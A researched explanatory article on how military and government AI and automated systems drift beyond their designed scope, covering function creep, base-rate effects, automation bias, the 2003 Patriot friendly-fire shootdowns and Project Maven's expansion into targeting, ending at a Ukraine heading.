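# How AI systems in military and government use come to exceed their designed scope

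## What counts as use beyond designed scope

Armed forces and government agencies use software to find and rank things such as aircraft on a radar screen, faces in a crowd and benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and to recommend what to do about them. Each system is built or bought for a particular job and usually tested for that job. Its use can then spread when an agency uses it on a larger population, passes its data to another department, or begins to treat its suggestions as decisions. Documented cases range from US air-defence batteries in the Iraq war of 2003 to the planning of strikes on Iran in 2026, and they involve welfare offices as well as armies.

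Many of these tools are decision-support systems, software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), when they relied heavily on hand-built decision trees. Developers have since moved towards machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from example data.

### Intended purpose and scope

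A system's intended purpose is the use for which its makers say they designed it, or for which its owners say they tested or approved it. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition.) Its scope is the set of limits on that use: the task, the people and places covered, the data used, the conditions and pace of operation, and the weight users give to the output. A system can exceed its scope without any change in its stated purpose, as would happen if a city approved cameras "to find wanted persons" at one railway station and the police later installed them at a hundred stations with a watchlist ten times as long. Often nobody has written the limits down carefully, which may be why CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a guide for commanders from a research centre at Georgetown University, begins with the question of whether a system's scope is well defined and understood.

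The clearest way to exceed a system's designed scope is to use it for a new purpose. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a face-recognition system, to speed up fare payment. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which followed six government and military systems from conception to current use, cites reports that by 2022 the authorities had detained 141 residents over protests after identifying them through Sfera. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of robot swarms in disaster response, describes how a humanitarian system built to map floods may later support border surveillance.

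The designed purpose of large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, is hard to define because their makers sell them for almost any use, but their safety tests cover a narrower range. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, reports that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell leave out international law and support for military decisions. A model that helps pick targets is therefore being used in a way those tests did not cover, even if its terms of sale allow it.

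Conditions can also change while a system's purpose stays the same. The people, data, place or pace of work may differ from those in the tests. Wood and colleagues discuss Primer's software, which scans and summarises intercepted Russian speech. An expression that is harmless in one region could look suspect to a system poorly trained in local speech. They also consider the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned to recognise targets from more than 800,000 image frames, which they calculate would make between four and nine hours of film. They doubt that this is enough, and the frame count doesn't show which weather, terrain and vehicles the images cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises the same worry about autonomous targeting in general. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained software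 will behave outside its training conditions, yet there are proposals to extend such targeting from the narrow setting of air defence to cities and ground combat.

A system may also gain more authority than anyone planned, as when its advice becomes the decision. This can happen without any formal change, since an officer or caseworker still signs off. SIPRI (2025), the peace research institute in Stockholm, compared decision-support systems for targeting with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, and found that the distinction can blur in practice. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the policy think tank IAPS, gives one reason, which is that the software structures the choice before a person makes it. A commander might, for example, pick one target from a list of five that the software produced. This growth in authority is hard to date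 because there may be no order, contract or software update that marks it.

### Why a new population voids an old test

The effect of a change in population is easy to underestimate. In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. An agency tests it on one population, then uses it on a larger one where true cases are rarer. Even if those rates hold, a larger share of the people it flags will be flagged wrongly.

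| | Tested population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True cases | 5,000 (5%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| True cases flagged (90%) | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Others wrongly flagged (1%) | 950 | 9,900 |
| All flags | 5,450 | 18,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 83% | about 48% |

The detector is exactly as good as it was. True cases have become rarer, and a flag is worth less as a result. Write *p* for the share of true cases in the population, *s* for the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* for the share of other people it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

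*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.01, a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a true case by 90. Odds of 5 to 95 become about 4.7 to 1, which is good evidence, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 0.9 to 1, slightly worse than a coin toss. Population size doesn't affect these odds, but it helps determine how many people the agency wrongly flags, which is 950 in the test and 9,900 afterwards.

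The example is also generous to the detector because it assumes that its error rates stay the same in the new population. If differences in that population raised the rate of wrongful flags from 1% to 2%, only about 31% of flags would be right. The agency could raise the threshold, the score above which the system flags a person, but it would then miss more of the true cases. The share of flags that were right in the test, 83%, depended on both the detector and the people tested, so it doesn't carry over to a different population.

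### Function creep

Use often expands gradually, as a system or its data spreads to purposes beyond the original one, usually without a new decision on the whole change. The usual name for this is function creep. Hundreds of publications a year used the phrase before anyone analysed it. In *The concept of function creep*, the Dutch legal scholar Koops (2021) defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

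In this definition, "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so there has to be some agreed purpose to depart from. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind. A system for paying fares becomes a different tool when it is used to find protesters, even if the cameras are the same. The change is imperceptible because it looks like more of the same while it is happening, and contestable because people can reasonably dispute whether the system should be doing this at all. Koops's list of related ideas includes the ratchet effect, in which a step is easy to take and hard to reverse, and the slippery-slope argument.

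Innovation also changes what systems do, but not all of it is called creep. Koops distinguishes creep by a lack of acknowledgement. The change causes concern partly because those involved have not sufficiently recognised that it is transformative and needs discussion. The word is pejorative and suggests stealth, but on this account it is useful because people can use it to call for the missing debate. Other writers use the term more loosely. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, a study of automated background checks, applies it to any unintended use of data for another purpose, gradual or sudden.

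In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that creep is normal for face recognition and similar systems because their makers build them to be repurposed. Kornweitz also describes a case in which a risk of harm arose without any change in function. The World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with the US data firm Palantir. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies, even though the programme said Palantir had no access to the personal records.

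Repurposing does seem to be routine, which is a good reason to expect creep. This does little to weaken Koops's definition, which depends on whether anyone acknowledged the change, not on how rare such changes are. The Syrian case does fall outside the definition, though it may be better evidence for stating a system's limits publicly than for broadening the term. Kornweitz's other question, about who gets to say what a system is for, is harder to answer. Where a ministry, a supplier and the people in the database would each give a different purpose, any choice of baseline favours some of them over others.

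Creep is also narrower than use beyond scope, because it covers only gradual change. A commander can exceed an air-defence battery's scope in an afternoon by sending it, in an emergency, to protect a kind of site for which nobody tested it.

### Malfunction and legitimate expansion

In the traditional engineering account that *Failure of Engineering Artifacts* examines, an item fails only when it stops performing a required function within acceptable limits. By that standard, the detector in the worked example never failed, because it kept catching 90% of true cases and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The fault lay in the decision to rely on it elsewhere. But the engineering account rests on a circular definition. The standard vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission defines a required function by the service it provides, and then defines a service as a set of functions.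 Until someone states what the system is for, a fault in the machine and a misuse of it are hard to tell apart.

Many expansions are legitimate. An organisation may openly decide to put a system to a new use, test it again under the new conditions and take responsibility for the result. European data-protection law allows for this. The General Data Protection Regulation limits the use of personal data to the purposes for which an organisation collected it, but, as *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) explains, the organisation may use the data for a new purpose if it obtains consent or if the new purpose is compatible with the old. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) describes other ways to reuse data for statistics and scientific research, where it is hard to foresee how the data will be useful.

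Some reuse is clearly beneficial. Kornweitz describes how researchers used a medical risk-scoring algorithm in a way its design did not include, inferring patients' race to check its scores for bias. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending on care to measure need. A rule against every new purpose would have prohibited this check. In defence, too, Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledge a serious case for autonomy, since software can process far more information than any human team can.

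These expansions differ from creep because someone with the authority to do so decided on the whole change, and fresh evidence showed that the system works in its new role. Legality is a weaker sign that an expansion isn't creep because, as Kornweitz notes, broad mandates allow police and intelligence agencies to override purpose limits in the name of national security. An openly decided expansion can still be a bad one, but its opponents know what the change is.

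### Opacity, speed and pressure

Opacity is the inability of users, overseers or affected people to see how a system produced an output or how an agency is using it. It is partly technical, because a trained model may store its patterns in a form that nobody can read, and partly the result of secrecy. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* finds that AI in warfare has been subject to minimal transparency, and Sania and colleagues found at most limited information on evaluation for four of their six systems. Outsiders who cannot see how a system is used cannot compare that use with its stated purpose. If opacity matters in a case, we would expect the new use to come to light late and from outside, through reporters, courts or leaks, and users to struggle to explain particular outputs. Opacity is a poor explanation where overseers knew about the new use from the start and allowed it.

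When an AI system produces output faster than people can check it, reviewers have less time for each case. A CSET report on military decision support quotes US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds. A reviewer with eight hours can spend ten minutes on each of 48 cases, but only one minute on each if the software produces 480. Wood and colleagues expect that in fast, highly automated combat the human may come to look like a bottleneck, which creates pressure to reduce the human role further. If speed caused the harm in a particular case, the time per check should have fallen as output grew, and a longer check should have caught the errors. More time would not have helped if the reviewers lacked the information they needed.

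Institutional pressure comes from deadlines, savings targets, wartime demand and the wish to be seen adopting new technology. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is an unusually explicit instance. War on the Rocks reports that the strategy set up a board with power to waive non-statutory testing requirements, and that it required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) warns that adoption is already outpacing the testing on which lawful use depends. If pressure caused an expansion, the records should show warnings or known gaps in testing that predate it, and a target or deadline that explains why managers went ahead. A similar office with the same software but no such target should have kept closer to the original use. If the records show that nobody had reason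 for doubt, ignorance explains the case better.

### Automation bias and human review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is at hand. Reviewers may defer to the machine even when they have plenty of time, and experiments with soldiers and officials have measured how readily people do so. Wood and colleagues note that how a system frames its recommendations can predispose people to take them for granted. The habit does more harm when a system is moved to a new population. A caseworker who learned to trust the detector when 83% of its flags were right cannot tell from the work itself that the figure is now 48%.

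The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Review may be thorough or nominal, and an organisation chart looks the same either way. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement and end up legitimising a system instead of restraining it. To tell whether review was thorough or nominal in a given case, it helps to know how long reviewers had, what they could see besides the machine's answer, how often they overruled it, and what happened to them when they did.

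### Simple automation

Several well-known cases involve no machine learning. The Patriot batteries of 2003 classified aircraft by programmed rules, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts by averaging a year's income. Neither system meets the definition of AI that Wood and colleagues take from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which includes the ability to learn from data. Both cases are still relevant to AI, because an agency can apply a system to a different population, treat an output as more authoritative than it is, or ignore a warning in the same way whether or not the software learns. The arithmetic of the detector is also the same for a neural network and a checklist. Real systems also combine machine learning with programmed rules. Sania and colleagues report that the police platform Chinese authorities use in Xinjiang gathers data with advanced computer vision but uses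 simple rules to determine whom to detain.

Wood and colleagues caution that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another, and that caution applies here. We can learn a good deal about institutions and operators from simple automation, but it is a poor guide to how trained software behaves in unfamiliar surroundings. An engineer can predict what simple automation will do by reading its rules, even bad ones, but a trained model may have no rules to read.

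## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three people aboard. Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system whose computer follows programmed rules. Several official inquiries examined what went wrong. An Army psychologist who had warned of the danger a decade before the shootdowns later published his own account.

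### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar tracks an object, and the computer compares its flight with stored profiles and labels it as, for instance, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The station also sends an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew then combine this information with other sources, such as reports from battalion headquarters, to judge whether the object is hostile and whether their orders allow them to fire.

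What happens next depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a launch goes ahead if the crew does nothing. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist for the Army.

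The case for the automatic mode is that an engagement with a ballistic missile is too complex and too short for a person to direct each step, and a crew that tries can be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. Early studies in which Hawley took part found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

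That restraint ended in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. The Army had by then upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident after the war and kept relying on automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks and urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, but he did not persuade them. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

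### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry, a Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

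The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base happened to meet them. In the inquiry's view, the Army should have set much tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq.

A working transponder would have prevented the attack. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure might have disabled Mode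 1 too.

The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The inquiry concluded that they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the command's finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Another was training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and put little emphasis on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would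 probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. According to Hawley, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing raid in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened on the ground. One battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected what looked like the same missile and judged that it was heading for its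 own position. The operators grew more confident with each report. But all three posts belonged to the same system, and what misled one could mislead the others, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

Accounts of the final order differ. In Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director there said only "Bring your launchers to ready", intending to prepare for an engagement. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. Hawley adds that there was no ballistic missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced the track. The interceptor uses its own seeker in the last stage of flight, and with no missile to find, it locked on to White's aircraft.

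Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley's account of the order. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battery that fired, and later reconstructed the events of that night from Army sources. They said that the soldiers could have opened a page of data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but that the launchers fired before anyone could check it. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight also changed to a missile on a battery's screen. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to look at the flight data, and the aircraft survived.

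Riggs's account warrants some caution because its sources are unnamed, the battalion's data recorders were not working, and its claim that the Tornado appeared on the radar screen as a cruise missile contradicts the British inquiry. But its story of the southern battery fits the inquiry's conclusion that, in the Tornado's case, a short delay would probably have exposed the error.

### How Iraq differed from the war the design assumed

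Neither loss involved a new purpose for Patriot. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the system's performance. It noted that Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles and that it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but that it had no assigned role against aircraft. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or loss of life.

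However, Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, and in 30 days of war there were only nine missiles to engage and some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. The same problem arises when a detector is moved to a population where true cases are rarer. Counting only the shots, Patriot wrongly fired on about one friendly flight in 20,000, yet two of its eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. At the same rate, a war with nine missiles and 900 friendly flights would have carried only about a 4% chance of losing even one friendly aircraft. This calculation is rough, because the risk varied between flights, but it shows how an error rate too small to notice in tests could kill people when many friendly aircraft were flying. With up to 62 Patriot units in the field, the task force estimated that there were millions of occasions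 when a battery had a friendly aircraft in view.

Crews also had less outside help than Patriot was designed to rely on. The task force said it was generally assumed that Patriot, airborne radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely share and match their tracks, but it judged the armed forces to be a long way from doing so. A battery's closest link was to its own battalion, and in some cases even that was weak. Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. A missing reply was therefore poor evidence that an aircraft was hostile, yet the Tornado's failure to reply contributed to the decision to fire on it.

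Patriot systems also displayed false missile tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers at a base in Kuwait track what appeared on their screens as an incoming missile but was actually a Navy F/A-18, until an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had never seen such phantom missiles before operating in Kuwait. According to an internal Army report that the Army posted online by mistake, a battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

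### Rules, training or conditions?

Bad classification rules largely explain the Tornado shootdown. Under tighter criteria, the computer would probably not have labelled a descending jet as a missile, and the crew would have had nothing to fire at in self-defence. The rules explain less about the F/A-18 if Hawley is right that the track came from interference. The rules were broad because the Army might have had to use Patriot against almost any enemy, but it was a mistake to leave them that way for a war against one enemy whose weapons were largely known.

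The evidence on training and crew error is mixed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the F/A-18 inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no detail. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that criticism hindsight, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. If both crews did what the Army had trained them to do, as Hawley believes, the content of the training is more likely to be at fault than the soldiers.

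Crews could learn to distrust the system. According to Riggs's sources, the day after the battery killed White, its crew saw fifteen missile symbols at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. This is a poor model for training, though, because the same distrust could have been disastrous if one of the fifteen had been a real missile.

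Patriot's use outside the conditions it was designed for explains more of the evidence than the rules or the training do, because it explains why both were wrong for Iraq. Firing early and trusting the computer makes sense when most fast objects coming towards a battery are missiles. The Defense Science Board task force reached much the same view, calling Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software a poor match for the conditions. The automatic mode is a weaker explanation for the Tornado shootdown. The British summary does not give the battery's mode and describes the crew as launching the missile, so a person may well have made that decision, relying on a computer's label. There is good evidence of an unintended automatic launch only in the F/A-18's case.

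Speed did more harm here than the other pressures that push a system past its scope. Opacity mattered less, since the data that would have revealed the F/A-18 error was on another page of the same display. The Army also had warnings before the first loss, from Hawley's 1992 paper, the exercises with Mode 4 and the false tracks in Jordan. A member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

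### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Inquiries can establish that crews trusted the system, but not how readily people in general defer to a machine when identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser was extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

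Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the recommendation came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge leads to overconfidence. People with a perfect practice score switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

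Switching to the advised answer is not always a sign of automation bias, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing between two answers.

The experiment also differs from a Patriot engagement in ways that could make real crews more or less deferential. Participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw the computer's answer first and never saw the aircraft. Nobody in the survey feared for their life, had sat through a long uneventful watch, had trained for months to trust the adviser or had seen it succeed repeatedly. The last difference may matter because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies.

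Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations, compared with 23% for the civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training against automation bias could be effective.

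That is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets needed advice less. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the civilians. Training can also have the opposite effect, as it did with the Patriot crews.

A larger study of soldiers found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare*, which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The experiments used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially when many bystanders might die, but more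 detailed information closed the gap (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

It is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to machines, but it is less relevant to Patriot, where the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them and that hesitating was the dangerous choice. Air defence crews can also err by rejecting a correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a computer that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

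### What changed, and what lasted

The firmest change came after the second loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

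The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning that covered every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board task force recommended repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defence systems and more control for Patriot's operators. The links have been slow to develop, and Behrens, a career Army air defence officer, describes a continuing struggle to make the services' systems, doctrine and organisations work together.

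The Army accepted that the system is not always right. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer, and that routine personnel moves still took soldiers out of the control station before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events did not go as expected and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

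## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to planning strikes

Project Maven, the best-known AI programme in the US military, began in 2017 as software that found objects in drone video. By 2026 a platform that grew out of it was helping American forces choose targets in Iran, match weapons to them and order the strikes. Maven's task changed, whereas Patriot in Iraq kept the same task while the conditions around it changed.

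Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in March 2026. Its central figure, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, ran Maven from 2017 to late 2021 and, according to Tech Policy Press, spoke to Manson every Friday for a year. In the review *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) found the book neutral but raised the possibility that Manson sometimes got a curated view.

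| Date | New function | Who led or ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Finding objects in drone video | Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work |
| 2018 | Analysing text, photographs and security-camera footage | Cukor's team |
| From 2018 | Showing detections on one platform, later the Maven Smart System | Cukor, with the data company Palantir |
| 2020 | Analysing satellite images and suggesting targets for artillery | Cukor and General Michael Kurilla of the 18th Airborne Corps |
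| 2022 | Locating Russian forces for Ukraine | The 18th Airborne Corps under General Christopher Donahue |
| From 2024 | Answering questions and proposing plans through a language model | Palantir and the Pentagon |
| March 2026 | Serving as a permanent part of command and control | Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg |

### A task where errors were tolerable

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded the project with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, using algorithms to detect and classify objects and alert analysts to them. If this worked, the team would bring similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence. Work therefore approved some expansion from the start, but the memo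 does not mention choosing weapons or ordering strikes.

According to Allen (2017), the Pentagon began with video because AI experts had advised it to find a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Allen also saw that the stakes might not stay low, because the same footage could help determine whether somebody was taking part in hostilities and was therefore a possible target.

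In public, the project's leaders were cautious about targeting. In the Department of Defense's 2017 article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor named 38 classes of object as the immediate focus and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor said AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon. But nobody presented drone video as the limit. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, called Maven a "spark" for AI across the whole department. In Democracy Now!'s interview *The AI War on Iran*, Manson said that Maven's backers were worried about China's military technology and saw AI as a way to achieve autonomy and faster warfare.

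This makes Maven's intended purpose hard to define. Its approved first task was narrow, but some of the people behind it had much larger aims.

### Early errors and a change of supplier

The team put its first algorithms into use by the end of 2017. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

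Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure, an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began. Both figures could be true if they measure different things. If some footage shows 100 people and vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80% of the objects, yet 56% of its detections are wrong. An analyst counting cars can tolerate false detections because each takes only a glance to dismiss, but an artillery officer could end up treating one as a target.

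The early algorithms were weakest at the distinctions that matter most in targeting. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, one of the suppliers, at one point gave up on finer categories and used only two, people and vehicles. The aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, but the difference can be only three pixels. Manson stresses that this early case doesn't represent today's algorithms.

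The programme kept growing anyway. In 2018 it reached more than 60 sites, and its algorithms were also analysing text, photographs, security-camera feeds and footage from surveillance balloons.

Google was one of the first suppliers. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be "in the business of war". Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and stopped the work. Not long after the controversy, the government exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests.

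Soldiers had been viewing Maven's detections in whatever program they already used for drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations on a dedicated platform, and Palantir's version won and became the Maven Smart System. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the team told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". From then on, Palantir, an outside company, had a strong commercial interest in finding more users and uses for Maven.

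### Targeting trials with the 18th Airborne Corps

Maven moved from intelligence into targeting in 2020 through the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which specialises in rapid deployment. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reconstructed the decision from interviews with those involved. The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations and found willing partners in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the corps, and its commander, Kurilla. The new direction used money that the intelligence community had planned to spend on analysis and caused friction between the two groups.

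Flexible contracts made the change easier. The team set goals for each 90-day development cycle instead of fixing detailed requirements in advance, and could replace suppliers quickly. Probasco considers this flexibility a strength, and it probably did help the team build useful software. But with no fixed requirements, the project's purpose could change without anyone having to justify the new one from scratch.

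OODA Loop describes a live test at the corps' base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. The test was part of a series called Scarlet Dragon, which had begun that year as a tabletop exercise in a basement, according to the Pentagon. The exercises came to be held three times a year. In a recent one, the Air Force loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport plane while its crew received targeting data through Maven.

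The most quoted figure for Maven's efficiency comes from these exercises. Probasco reports that about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. This compares an exercise with a war. Crews in an exercise fire at practice targets on a range, without an enemy trying to deceive them or civilians moving through the area. The figure also doesn't show that the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2,000. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the system a "C".

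Army leaders wanted to go faster still, with artillery units making 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to assess a tank in an empty field, but it is hardly enough for a building whose occupants nobody has identified.

### Ukraine in 2022

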